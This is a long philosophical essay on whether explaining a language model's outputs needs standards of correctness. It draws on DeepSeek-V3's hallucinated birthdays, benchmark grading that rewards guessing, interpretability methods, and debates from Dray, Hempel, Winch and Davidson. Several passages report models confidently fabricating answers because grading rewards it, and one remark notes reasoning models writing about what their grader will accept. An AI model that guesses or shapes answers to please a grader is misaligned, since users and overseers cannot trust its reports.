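# Whether explaining AI behaviour requires the standards by which the system's outputs are judged

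## The question, and three kinds of standard

Explaining an AI system's behaviour means saying why it produced a given output, such as a chatbot's answer or a game-playing program's move. Philosophers argued about how to explain human actions long before language models existed. Some held that causes and general laws explain a person's action in the same way they explain the fall of a stone. Others held that understanding an action requires seeing why it was right or reasonable from the agent's point of view. The same dispute arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they produce sentences, which people judge true or false, sensible or foolish, almost as they read them. It remains unsettled whether an explanation of a model's output has to include a standard of that sort and, if it does, whose standard it should be.

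In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source language model, was asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model gave three different dates in three attempts: 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination.

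Why did the model answer 03-07? Calling the answer false applies an *observer's standard*, meaning whatever the person explaining the system counts as true, correct or reasonable. This standard identifies the error that needs explaining, but by itself it explains little. The other two dates are just as false, so falsity cannot be why the model gave this one.

Another possible explanation is that the model guesses because guessing was rewarded. This appeals to a *grading standard*, meaning the loss, reward, rubric or test used to score a system's outputs in training or evaluation. If the tests that shaped the model gave a point for a right date and nothing for "I don't know", a model that guessed would have scored better than one that abstained.

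Or one might say that the model took 3 July to be Kalai's birthday. This ascribes to it an *operative standard*, a distinction between better and worse outputs that the system itself applies in producing them (here, between true and false claims). A system may have no such standard, and there is reason to doubt that this model had one. A model that had stored one date would presumably have given it all three times. It may have distinguished only between strings that look like a date in the requested format and strings that do not, a test all three answers pass, or it may have applied no standard.

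### How training scores an output

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they split a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and run it through a neural network, which assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point. The grading standard at this stage is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, to reduce the loss. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so false sentences serve as targets just as true ones do.

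Purging the falsehoods would not cure the problem. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted in this way will tend to generate errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof compares writing with sorting. Suppose a classifier has to sort candidate outputs into valid and erroneous ones, with half the examples of each kind. Any language model can serve as such a classifier: count an output as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. The two error rates then stand in this relation:

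generation error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous outputs, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that the paper argues is small after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a classifier that was not trained on a particular person's birthday cannot classify the candidate dates well. Each person also has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, so |V|/|E| is small and the lower bound on the error rate is substantial. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts.

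Post-training follows pretraining and often uses reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. When the grader is a reward model fitted to human preferences, it can pick up weaknesses in human judgment. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

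Public tests push the same way. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine score answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Under such a scheme a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so even a one-in-365 stab at a birthday is worth making. The authors propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and charging t/(1−t) points for a mistake. The expected score of an answer becomes

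p − (1−p) × t/(1−t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, and the blind birthday guess loses almost nine on average. Nothing about Kalai's birthday has changed between the two schemes, and the observer's verdict on 03-07 is the same under both. Only the grading standard has moved, and it has turned the guess from a good bet into a very bad one.

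The operative standard can differ from both. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), in a survey of why models hallucinate, contrasts more pessimistic accounts with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that the confidence they assign roughly tracks how often they are right. So a model may have usable information about its own uncertainty and still produce a confident answer. If that happened with the birthday, "the model treated the claim as true" would be the wrong explanation, because although the model had something like a distinction between the known and the unknown, that distinction did not affect its answer.

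### Looking inside, and reading what the model writes

To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to look at more than the final answer. As a network processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, from the list before it. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, the activations differ with every input, and they hold whatever the network has extracted from the prompt so far. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read a piece of information from the activations, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true.

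A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers may delete part of the activations (ablation), copy activations from one run into another (patching) or push them in a chosen direction (steering), and then see whether the output changes. A probe that detected uncertainty in DeepSeek-V3 would not by itself explain the birthday answer. Researchers would also have to alter the uncertainty signal and see whether the model then abstained or kept guessing.

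In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) combine these tests into a definition adapted from earlier work by Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries enough information about the property for a probe to succeed, and only if removing that information makes the network worse at its task. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, which means that a researcher can patch in activations from elsewhere and make the network more likely to mistake an input for one that has the property. This last condition matters most for an argument about standards, because it makes error part of the definition and gives it a causal test. But somebody still has to know which inputs really have the property, so the test depends partly on the observer's standard.

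Another source of evidence is the *chain of thought*, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, wrote the word out letter by letter, checked each letter and answered 1. Kalai and colleagues suggest that part of the trouble is that the network receives tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, where a person sees eight letters. R1's text looks like a statement of the rule it was applying, and some reasoning models even write about what their grader will accept. But the text alone cannot establish whether it describes the computation that produced the answer.

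### The dispute between Dray and Hempel

"Why did the model say 3 July?" can mean two things. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, the standard statement of the view that explanation works by general laws, distinguishes requests for an explanation of a fact from requests for grounds for believing a claim. A user who asks a chatbot why it gave an answer may want to know what produced the answer but instead be given grounds for believing it.

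Even when the question is clearly about what happened, there are two ways to answer it. A *causal explanation* cites what produced an output, without saying whether the output was right. A *reason-giving explanation* shows that the output was the appropriate one given some beliefs, goals or rules. The philosopher of history William Dray thought that historians explain individual actions in the second way, and that they are right to. He was willing to suppose for the sake of argument that actions fall under laws, but he denied that finding the law would give historians the understanding they want, which comes from seeing that the action was the thing to do.

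*Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) compares two rival patterns of explanation. Dray's pattern is: the agent was in a situation of kind C; in such a situation, the thing to do is x; therefore the agent did x. Hempel's pattern is: the agent was in a situation of kind C; the agent was rational at the time; any rational agent in such a situation will probably do x; therefore the agent did x.

Hempel's main objection, which he restated in *Dispositional Explanation and the Covering-Law Model* (1976), is that Dray's middle premise expresses a norm, and a norm cannot explain why the agent did in fact do x. Explaining that requires a descriptive sentence, roughly that the agent was disposed to act in accordance with the norm. The objection seems correct as far as it goes. If two people are in the same situation, where x is the thing to do, and only one of them does it, the norm holds for both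 and so cannot account for the difference between them.

The birthday case has the same gap. "Guessing maximises the expected score under right-or-wrong grading" is a premise of Dray's kind. Kalai and colleagues prove it, and it holds for any test-taker, including one that never guesses. Explaining DeepSeek-V3's answer also requires the premise that training disposed this model to give answers that score well. That is an empirical claim about a particular network, which no theorem about optimal test-taking can establish.

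Dray's side can reply that Hempel's repair mentions the norm. To report that an agent is disposed to act in accordance with a principle, one has to state the principle, and to call an agent rational, one needs some idea of what rationality requires. Hempel can answer that stating a rule is different from endorsing it. An auditor can report that a clerk always rounds halves up without holding that halves ought to be rounded up. That seems fair, though the explanation still contains the rule. A window pane's brittleness is also a disposition, but one can describe it completely (it breaks when struck) without mentioning anything the glass gets right or wrong.

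The question is whether an explanation of an AI system's output must include the standard itself, or only the fact that the system conforms to it. If a network is like the pane, a full description of its dispositions need not include any standard, and it is only the observer who calls its outputs correct or incorrect. If it is more like the clerk, an explanation that omitted the rule would be a long list of outputs that didn't show what they have in common. Conforming to a standard also doesn't entail applying it. A system can conform by accident, or because its trainers selected for outputs that happen to fit, and in neither case does it follow that the system itself distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones.

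There are three main answers. The first is that causes and mechanisms are enough to explain the system's behaviour. The second is that an interpreter has to begin by assuming that the system is largely right by the interpreter's own standards, which philosophers call the principle of charity. The third is that the interpreter must first recover the system's own standards, however odd they look from outside, because until then it is unclear even what the output was an attempt to do.

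### What mechanistic interpretability claims to explain

The view that causes suffice has respectable support from the philosophy of science. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that four established accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks as they would to any other phenomenon. Two of the accounts are based on laws or statistical regularities, and two on causal processes or mechanisms. A network's complexity may make an explanation hard for people to understand, but on their view it remains an explanation. None of the four accounts requires a judgement about whether the network's output was correct.

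*Mechanistic interpretability*, the research field that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, applies this view. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as finding mechanisms in the sense familiar from biology, meaning parts and activities whose organisation produces the behaviour. A researcher who knows the mechanism can work out where to intervene and what should happen as a result.

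Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a stricter definition, under which an explanation must meet four conditions:

- It is model-level: it concerns the neural network itself and leaves aside the larger software system around it. Reading a chain of thought therefore falls outside the field.
- It is ontic: it refers to things really present in the network, and a convenient fiction that happens to predict well will not do.
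- It is causal-mechanistic: it follows the process step by step from input to output without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

They also say that a good explanation has to reproduce the network's intermediate activations as well as its outputs, because two programs can give the same answers in different ways. They contrast causal-mechanistic explanation with explanation by purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. On this view, "the model guessed because guessing scores well" is not part of mechanistic interpretability unless someone can find a computation in the network that it describes.

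Ayonrinde and Jaburi do allow the interpreter's interests a role. They hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts its user already has and on what the user means to do with it. Williams and colleagues likewise doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and would choose between divisions by how well they serve understanding, prediction and control. These are standards for judging explanations, so using them does not mean that explaining a system requires the observer's standard for judging its outputs. A geologist also picks a scale to suit the purpose, without needing a standard by which rocks are right or wrong.

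A more serious difficulty comes from the levels at which researchers want explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, whose lowest level covers the physical machinery, whose middle level covers the algorithm, and whose top level covers what the goal of a computation is and why it is appropriate. They want causal explanations at the top level as well as the algorithmic one, and it is hard to see how anyone could say why a computation is appropriate without some standard of success. Williams and colleagues meet a related problem when they separate the vehicle of a representation, the pattern inside the network that does the causal work, from its content, what the pattern stands for. The vehicles have the same effects on one another whatever anyone calls them. On their account, the content makes sense of the sequence, and a researcher who wants to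 cite it has to say what fixes it, and whether one can fix it without first deciding which of the network's outputs are correct.

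## The Zande poison oracle: explaining a practice by its own rules

The best-known case for working out a practice's own standards before explaining it concerns the poison oracle of the Azande, a people of Central Africa. The Azande gave poison to chickens to find out who had harmed them and whether their plans were safe. By the standards of most European observers, this method could not answer either question. Since the 1960s, philosophers, anthropologists and sociologists have argued over whether that judgment belongs in an explanation of why the Azande consulted the oracle.

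### How the oracle worked

Most of what the disputants know comes from one anthropologist, E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who worked in the Anglo-Egyptian Sudan in the late 1920s. He based his conclusions in *Witchcraft* (1935) on twenty months among the Azande, and published his full account, *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande*, in 1937. Eva Gillies describes the procedure in her introduction to an abridged edition, published in Brazil as *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (2005). The poison, *benge*, was a red powder from a forest creeper. An operator mixed it with water and squeezed the liquid into the beak of a small fowl. Violent convulsions usually followed and sometimes killed the bird, but many birds recovered and some seemed unaffected. Chemists in England analysed a sample and found that it resembled strychnine.

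Evans-Pritchard also photographed consultations. The Pitt Rivers Museum's catalogue entry for one of these pictures, *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, notes that people met away from their homes, often at the edge of the fields, for secrecy and to avoid pollution and witchcraft. While the operator handled the bird, a questioner sat nearby and addressed his questions to the poison.

The parties agreed beforehand whether the death of the poisoned fowl would mean yes or no. *Understanding a Primitive Society* (Mounce, 1973) discusses one of Evans-Pritchard's examples. A man asks whether Ndoruma has put bad medicines on the roof of his hut. The fowl dies, which means yes. The operator then doses another fowl, and the man asks whether the oracle was right to name Ndoruma. This time survival means yes. The fowl survives, which confirms the first answer, because a verdict stands only if one fowl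 dies and the other lives.

The check is useful even by an outsider's standards, because it stops the strength of the poison from favouring one answer. Suppose that the poison kills any fowl with probability q, whatever the question. A confirmed yes (the first bird dies, the second lives) and a confirmed no (the first lives, the second dies) then each have probability q(1−q). If a strong batch kills nine birds in ten, a single test gives a yes 90% of the time. With the check, 9% of consultations end in a confirmed yes, 9% in a confirmed no, and 82% in no verdict. Any verdict is therefore as likely to be yes as no, however strong the poison. But this doesn't explain why the Azande trusted the oracle, because they consulted it to learn about Ndoruma, not to get a random answer.

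The Azande also acted on the oracle's answer. Gillies writes that in the days of the Zande kings, the serious cases before a prince's court were typically witchcraft and adultery, and the prince's oracle decided them. Other evidence could count against a man accused of adultery, but only the oracle's verdict was conclusive, so his best defence was to ask for the oracle to be consulted. The colonial government refused to admit the oracle as evidence.

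The oracle's answers sometimes conflicted with each other or with events. The philosopher Peter Winch's *Para comprender a una sociedad primitiva*, the Spanish translation of his 1964 essay *Understanding a Primitive Society*, lists the explanations the Azande had ready: the *benge* (the oracle poison) was bad, the operator was ritually unclean, witchcraft had interfered with the oracle, or the question, as worded, had no straight answer. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) calls such explanations "secondary elaborations", the anthropologist Robin Horton's term. They protect the general belief by accounting for each failure separately.

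### The witch and his clan

The case that divides the commentators concerns inheritance. Azande thought of witchcraft as a substance in the witch's body, and a family that wanted to clear its name could have a dead kinsman's intestines examined for it. The substance passed down the male line, and a Zande clan was a group of people whom descent through males connected. To an outsider the rest seems to follow:

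1. The sons of a witch are all witches, and a man is a witch only if his father was one.
2. The men of a clan all descend, father to son, from the same ancestor.
3. So if one of them is a witch, the ancestor was a witch, and so are all the others.
4. Equally, if one of them is not a witch, none of them is.

As Winch points out, a few positive post-mortems scattered among the clans would soon prove that everybody was a witch, and a few negative ones in the same clans would prove that nobody was. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande saw the sense of this argument but did not accept its conclusion. A man with a proven witch among his dead relatives might say that the relative was illegitimate, which protected the man but did not resolve the general difficulty.

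Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande failed to perceive the contradiction because they had no theoretical interest in the matter and because the situations in which they talked about witchcraft never forced them to confront it. This causal explanation is plausible, but it depends on there being a contradiction to perceive. The observer has therefore already applied their own standard in describing what needs to be explained.

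### Winch's argument

Evans-Pritchard did not think the Azande were stupid or illogical. He wrote that he had taken his own belief that rain has physical causes from his society, not from observation or inference, just as people elsewhere take over the belief that magic can bring rain. He also thought that if witchcraft causes illness, it is logical to ask an oracle who the witch is. In his view, the premise was wrong because notions of witchcraft, unlike scientific notions, do not agree with objective reality.

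Winch accepts nearly all of this but rejects the last step. He grants that a scientific hypothesis must be checked against something independent of what anyone thinks, but argues that people can state what an experiment has shown only in the terms of the science concerned. Someone who knows no physics may watch a whole physics experiment and still be unable to report the result. Winch infers that the distinction between the real and the unreal gets its meaning from the activity in which people draw it. To say that science as a whole agrees with reality while magic as a whole does not, Evans-Pritchard needs a sense of "reality" that belongs to neither, but he never supplies one. Instead, he uses the scientific sense to judge magic, which may not be a kind of science.

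Winch then describes how the Azande act on the oracle's answers rather than treating them as hypotheses. If the oracle reveals that witchcraft threatens a plan, they drop the plan, and the question of what would have happened if they had gone ahead never arises. Consulting the oracle is their main way of deciding how to act, and Winch says that without it they would be as lost as an engineer who had to build a bridge without mathematics.

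To deal with the contradiction, Winch borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the example, whoever starts a game can always win by a simple trick, but nobody has noticed. Once someone points the trick out, the players can no longer try to win in the old way, and the game is spoiled. If witchcraft were to the Azande what a theory is to a scientist, the argument about clans should have spoiled it in the same way. But the Azande followed the argument and went on as before. Winch takes this as evidence that their notions of witchcraft were never a theoretical system for understanding the world, and that the European who pushes them to a contradiction is making a category mistake.

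If Winch is right, an anthropologist who asks why the Azande put up with a contradiction in their theory of witchcraft is looking for the cause of something that did not occur. More evidence about causes would not correct this error, because the error is in the description. Winch illustrates the point with a parody. Evans-Pritchard had written that a Zande is immersed in mystical notions, so well connected that experience always seems to confirm them. Winch swaps "Zande" with "European" and "mystical" with "scientific", and thinks the resulting passage is just as acceptable. He rejects the further claim that the European is right and the Zande wrong. In *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion*, Dennis and Rooke call this kind of step a "Winch moment", the point where an analyst smuggles in something the analysis did not require.

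### Why Winch denied that this was relativism

Winch rejected the idea that each society has its own truth, though many readers have since attributed it to him. Overing, in *Introduction*, summarises him as arguing that people get their sense of what is real from their society's customary ways of talking. But Steven Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, quotes him as saying that to give up the idea that beliefs must be checkable against something independent is to "plunge straight into an extreme Protagoran relativism". For Winch, God's reality has its place in the religious use of language but does not depend on what anyone cares to say.

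He also did not hold that everything people do in the name of magic is rational. A Zande can consult the oracle badly, as a scientist can botch an experiment. He was willing to call European black magic irrational, because nobody can understand a black mass without first understanding the Christian Mass, and the religion that gives the Mass its sense also condemns the black mass. Zande magic does not depend on European science in that way, so European science does not provide similar grounds for calling it irrational.

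Sharrock (2009), in *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality*, defends this reading with everyday examples. Someone who asks "Is that a real fiver?" wants to know whether a banknote is forged, while someone who asks "Is that a real leg?" wants to know whether a leg is artificial, and people check the two in different ways. Neither is an instance of a general question, "What is real?" Sharrock also notes that Winch relied on Evans-Pritchard's reports throughout, which he could not have done if he had thought the Azande unintelligible to outsiders.

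The 1964 essay supports the denial, though Winch had given his critics some excuse. *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) argued that criteria of logic arise out of ways of living and make sense only within them. Winch's examples were that it is illogical in science to ignore a properly conducted experiment, and in religion to pit one's strength against God's. Read strictly, this leaves no standard for checking one way of living from the standpoint of another.

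### Whether some standards have to be shared

Alasdair MacIntyre, whose criticism of the 1958 book prompted the essay, thought that Winch had left out the most important part of the explanation. MacIntyre argued that people criticise and improve their own criteria, so an explanation of why a society takes certain criteria to be rational begins with the fact that they are rational. Nobody can give that explanation without using norms of their own. His example was the Zande belief that certain rites protect the common welfare. If disaster follows a rite, the Azande say that somebody present had evil thoughts. An outsider can see what would refute the belief (a proper rite and no evil thoughts, followed by disaster), but the Azande can never establish that this has happened. MacIntyre said that anyone who even raises the possibility of refutation is using ideas of effectiveness that come from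 science and technology.

Winch replied by asking whose rationality MacIntyre meant. Something can seem rational to people only by their own understanding of rationality. MacIntyre moves from criteria that seem rational to them to criteria that are rational by our standards, which works only if the two coincide, and that is the point in dispute. The idea of one thing affecting another also varies, even within our own society. What made John get married is not the same kind of thing as what made the aeroplane crash. Winch suggests that the harvest rites may be a way of living with the fact that crops can fail whatever anyone does, rather than an agricultural technique. In his view, the interpreter has to extend familiar concepts to make room for a category that European thought lacks, not abandon them and think like a Zande.

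He does concede that to say a people has a language is already to say that it has some concept of rationality. Lukes (1967) builds his case on this point in *Some problems about rationality*. Unless the members of a society distinguish true from false, an outsider cannot even agree with them about which object they are pointing at. And unless they see that the truth of a statement excludes the truth of its denial, they cannot reason or tell one another anything. If a people lacked these standards, an observer would have no grounds for crediting them with any beliefs, let alone a strange logic.

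Lukes credits the philosopher Martin Hollis with a further argument, that everybody predicts and that prediction would be absurd unless there were events to predict. Hollis held that a translator needs a "bridgehead", a set of simple beliefs about everyday things that both sides hold and express in much the same situations. Donald Davidson later turned a related thought into a general argument against incommensurable conceptual schemes.

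In Lukes's view, an explanation needs local criteria as well as the observer's universal ones. The local criteria, which a fieldworker has to discover, determine what counts in that society as a good reason, and even as true. For example, the Nuer, another people whom Evans-Pritchard studied, say that a twin is a bird, and only their religion shows how to take the remark. An observer who ignores the local criteria misses the point that a belief has for those who hold it. The universal criteria are needed to ask how a false belief escapes criticism, as Evans-Pritchard plainly did when he gave twenty-two reasons why the Azande do not perceive the futility of their magic.

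The shared minimum requires only that the Azande avoid contradiction in general, and their response to the argument about clans suggests that they could recognise one. It does not establish that they held premises 1 and 2 in the strict form that the contradiction needs, though, so Winch's demand for context stands here. But Lukes also quotes the anthropologist Ernest Gellner's complaint that an interpreter who decides in advance to find a sensible reading will always find one, and will then report, as though it were a discovery, that no society believes anything absurd. Winch therefore needs some evidence that could count against a charitable reading.

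### Whether the oracle was meant to find things out

Mounce provides evidence of that kind. He accepts Winch's argument about reality but thinks it proves less than Winch supposed. The argument shows that Zande magic may contain a real distinction between getting things right and getting them wrong, so we still have to look at the practice to see what the distinction is.

Mounce points to the second fowl. If the oracle's yes simply made Ndoruma guilty, a second test would have nothing to check. The second test resembles a prudent person's check on a witness who may be unreliable, and it makes sense only if the questioner wants to know about something independent of the oracle. The excuses for failure also suggest this, since people who did not care whether a pronouncement came true would not need to explain why it had not. For contrast, Mounce describes a scene from Tolstoy in which Caucasian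 tribesmen, cornered by Russian cavalry, sing a death lament and bind themselves to one another with leather thongs. They are not trying to learn or change anything. Winch's account would fit a practice like this lament, but the oracle looks quite different.

This objection is damaging because it uses Winch's own method. Mounce judges the oracle by the standard that the Azande themselves apply, not by that of science, and finds that their standard includes truth about who did what. The argument is strongest for questions like the one about the roof, which an eyewitness could have answered. It is weaker when someone asks whether witchcraft threatens a plan and will drop the plan if the answer is yes.

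Horton, as Lukes reports him, goes further and treats traditional African religion as theory in much the same sense as science. Its practitioners look for unity beneath apparent diversity and for causes beyond the reach of common sense, and some of the connections they find are probably real. A diviner who traces an illness to spirits usually also names the hatreds and jealousies that brought the spirits in, and quarrels can make people ill. Horton thinks these systems lack the awareness of alternatives that science has. If he is right, comparing the oracle with science is not a category mistake.

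When a granary collapses, the Azande see that termites have eaten the supports, just as Europeans would. They invoke witchcraft to explain why the collapse harmed someone. The evidence is mixed on whether this is a theory that completes the causal explanation, as Horton would say, or an answer to a question outside science, which is closer to Winch's view. The Azande checked the oracle's verdict by giving poison to a second fowl, which shows that they cared about being right, but not that they had a general theory they would have given up for a better one.

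### The symmetry principle

Barry Barnes and David Bloor, two sociologists associated with Edinburgh, held that most of this argument is irrelevant to explanation. Bloor's *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) set out what is now called the *symmetry principle*, which holds that the same kinds of cause must explain true and false beliefs, and rational and irrational ones. In *Relativism, Rationalism and the Sociology of Knowledge* (1982), the two claimed that every belief, true or false, owes its credibility to local causes that somebody has to find, such as who taught it, which authorities back it, what it is useful for, and what happens to those who doubt it. They did not claim that all beliefs are equally true.

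Barnes and Bloor's principle directly opposes MacIntyre's view. MacIntyre begins the explanation with the rationality of a criterion, while for Barnes and Bloor "because it is rational" merely repeats the observer's approval. Evans-Pritchard's remark about rain already contains half of their principle, since he gives upbringing as the cause of both his own belief and the belief in rain magic. He adds that only his own belief agrees with the facts. Barnes and Bloor could accept this and still leave it out of the explanation.

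Bloor also offers a different account of the clan case. Suppose a visiting anthropologist tells us that bomber pilots are murderers, because a murderer is someone who deliberately kills people and bomber pilots do that. We see the force of the argument but do not accept the conclusion. If pressed, we distinguish killing in war from other killing. Bloor thinks the Azande would do the same if their institutions were ever at stake. Logic alone does not decide which inferences a society accepts, so there are social causes to look for in both cases.

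Critics call both Winch and the Edinburgh sociologists Barnes and Bloor relativists, a label that Barnes and Bloor accept and Winch refuses. Barnes and Bloor want a causal science of belief, in which a society's rules are among the things to explain. Winch doubts that such a science could even identify its subject, because a dead fowl is a verdict only under the rules of the oracle. Strychnine explains why the bird died, but not why its death meant that Ndoruma was guilty. Of the three answers, Barnes and Bloor favour explaining by causes, and Winch favours recovering a practice's own standards.

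The sociologists have a good case against using the observer's verdict on a belief to explain why people hold it. A belief's falsity does not explain why anyone holds it, just as falsity did not explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave one wrong birthday and not another. Their critics can object that truth does help explain belief, since people believe that termites eat granaries largely because they have watched it happen. Bloor replies that the physical world acts on everybody, including people whose theories are false, so a symmetrical explanation should include it for true and false beliefs alike. This answers the objection about causes, but interpretation is still necessary. Before anyone can look for the causes of the belief that Ndoruma is guilty, somebody has to establish that the questioner believes this, and here Winch and Lukes both have a claim that the symmetry principle does not affect.

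### Whether a language model can follow a rule

Winch's approach carries over to a language model only if the model, like the Azande, has rules for an interpreter to recover. In his 1958 book, Winch follows Wittgenstein in arguing that someone follows a rule only if they could make a mistake, meaning a departure from something established that other people could in principle notice and correct. Regular behaviour is not enough, since any run of behaviour fits some rule. Winch compares a dog that obeys a command with a pupil who continues a series of numbers. Past training explains what both do now, but the dog has only been conditioned to respond, whereas the pupil knows the right way to go on.

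Pretraining looks more like the dog's conditioning, since the only error it involves is the loss, which the developers defined. DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays were mistakes in Winch's sense only if the model was departing from a rule it was following. But being conditioned at the start doesn't show that the model follows no rules. Wittgenstein thought that children also begin by being drilled, and they still learn to count.

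Much therefore depends on the shared practice, and Wittgenstein's readers disagree about it. In *Alone Together*, Beran reports several of their views. Gubelmann holds that language models still lack linguistic understanding but could in principle reach it, because mastering a language consists in using it. Ground cautions that we may have to distinguish use from mere usage. Abdel-Rahman uses Wittgenstein to argue against critics of AI such as Noam Chomsky and Robert Brandom, whose picture of intelligence he considers too closely modelled on human beings. Williams argues that treating a chatbot as a person is a "parasitic" case of the attitude people take towards each other.

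*LLM forms of life* makes the sceptical case most directly. For Wittgenstein, speaking is part of an activity, and many such activities involve making commitments or establishing relationships. It is hard to see how a system like ChatGPT could do either. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton asks whether a model has said anything when it answers a question with "The capital of France is Paris". He notes that theories of language built around human speakers seem ill-suited to systems that write fluently without the minds those theories presuppose.

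The point about commitment can be tested. A person who answers a question with a date has taken a position, and must defend or withdraw it if they give a different date a minute later. DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates in three attempts, and its first answer did not bind it in the second. This is evidence against a commitment about this birthday, but it comes from one older model, and other models could still be bound by their earlier claims. A model that corrected itself when a user pointed out a conflict would at least behave more like a participant, though the correction might come either from the rule or from training on conversations in which people back down.

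A chatbot can also be compared to the poison rather than to the Azande. In a consultation, the questioner addresses the poison, *benge*, and treats the result as its answer. The people involved follow the oracle's rules when they decide what will count as an answer, test it a second time and explain the failures, but nobody supposes that the poison follows them. A chatbot's users do much the same as these people when they rephrase a question, ask it again or blame a bad answer on a bad prompt. On this comparison, the practice is real and has standards, but the standards belong to the users and developers. Recovering them would explain why people consult the model, but not why it answers as it does.

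The comparison does not extend to training. Nobody adjusts the poison after a wrong verdict, but developers adjust a model thousands of times to fit what graders accept, so human standards shape its dispositions. Whether the model itself applies those standards is a separate question. To show that it does, an interpreter would need to find a check the model makes on its own answers that can change what it goes on to say, as the Azande used a second fowl to check the oracle's first verdict.

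## An unknown speaker: interpretation by assuming agreement

Hollis thought that a translator needs a bridgehead of simple beliefs that both sides share. The American philosopher Donald Davidson went further and argued that an interpreter has to take the speaker to be right about most things. He reached this conclusion by asking how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker with no dictionary, no bilingual helper and no idea of what the speaker thinks, a task he called *radical interpretation*. If he is right, explaining an action by citing a belief always relies on an observer's standard, because the observer needs that standard to find out what the belief is.

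### Solving for Karl

The problem is clearest in David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974). Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he has moved, what light and sound have reached him, and what he would have done if things had gone differently. We know nothing about his mind or his language, and we must work out from the physical facts what he believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean.

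Lewis was not advising fieldworkers, who never have so much information. He wanted to know how the physical facts about Karl could settle the facts about his mind, and he proposed six constraints on any solution:

- Charity: Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire, in our opinion.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
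- Truthfulness: he tries not to utter a sentence unless it is true, and expects the same of the people he talks to.
- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

He took these constraints from the common-sense theory that everybody uses to understand other people, and he thought they implicitly define belief, desire and meaning. Karl might have no beliefs, but if he has any, they must more or less fit the constraints, because nothing that badly broke them would count as a set of beliefs.

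Suppose Karl's arm goes up when the chair of a meeting asks who is in favour of a motion. He may want the motion to pass, or he may want to defeat it and think the chair asked who was against. Both explanations give him a good reason to raise his arm, so an interpreter can't choose between them by Rationalization alone. Under Charity, the first is better because the second makes him wrong about what the chair said. The interpreter should prefer the second only if something in the physical facts, such as a noisy room, would account for the mistake.

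### The ketch and the yawl

When the behaviour to be explained is speech, we may also not know what the speaker's words mean. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) describes a case where you and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may have seen the boat correctly and use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, the second explanation is more likely.

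The remark alone fits both explanations. Davidson says that holding a sentence true is the "vector of two forces", what the speaker means by it and what the speaker believes. An interpreter who observes only the result can't recover either component, since a change in one can always make up for a change in the other. With a friend, you already know what most of his words mean and most of what he believes, and only one word is in doubt, but a radical interpreter starts without knowing the speaker's meanings or beliefs.

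In 1960 W. V. Quine, Davidson's mentor, had posed a similar problem, which he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past and a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai". A linguist would have said "Lo, a rabbit" in the speaker's place, so she tries that as a translation. Labinaz explains in *Rationality in Linguistic Interpretation* that the same behaviour would fit "rabbit parts" or "temporal stage of a rabbit" just as well.

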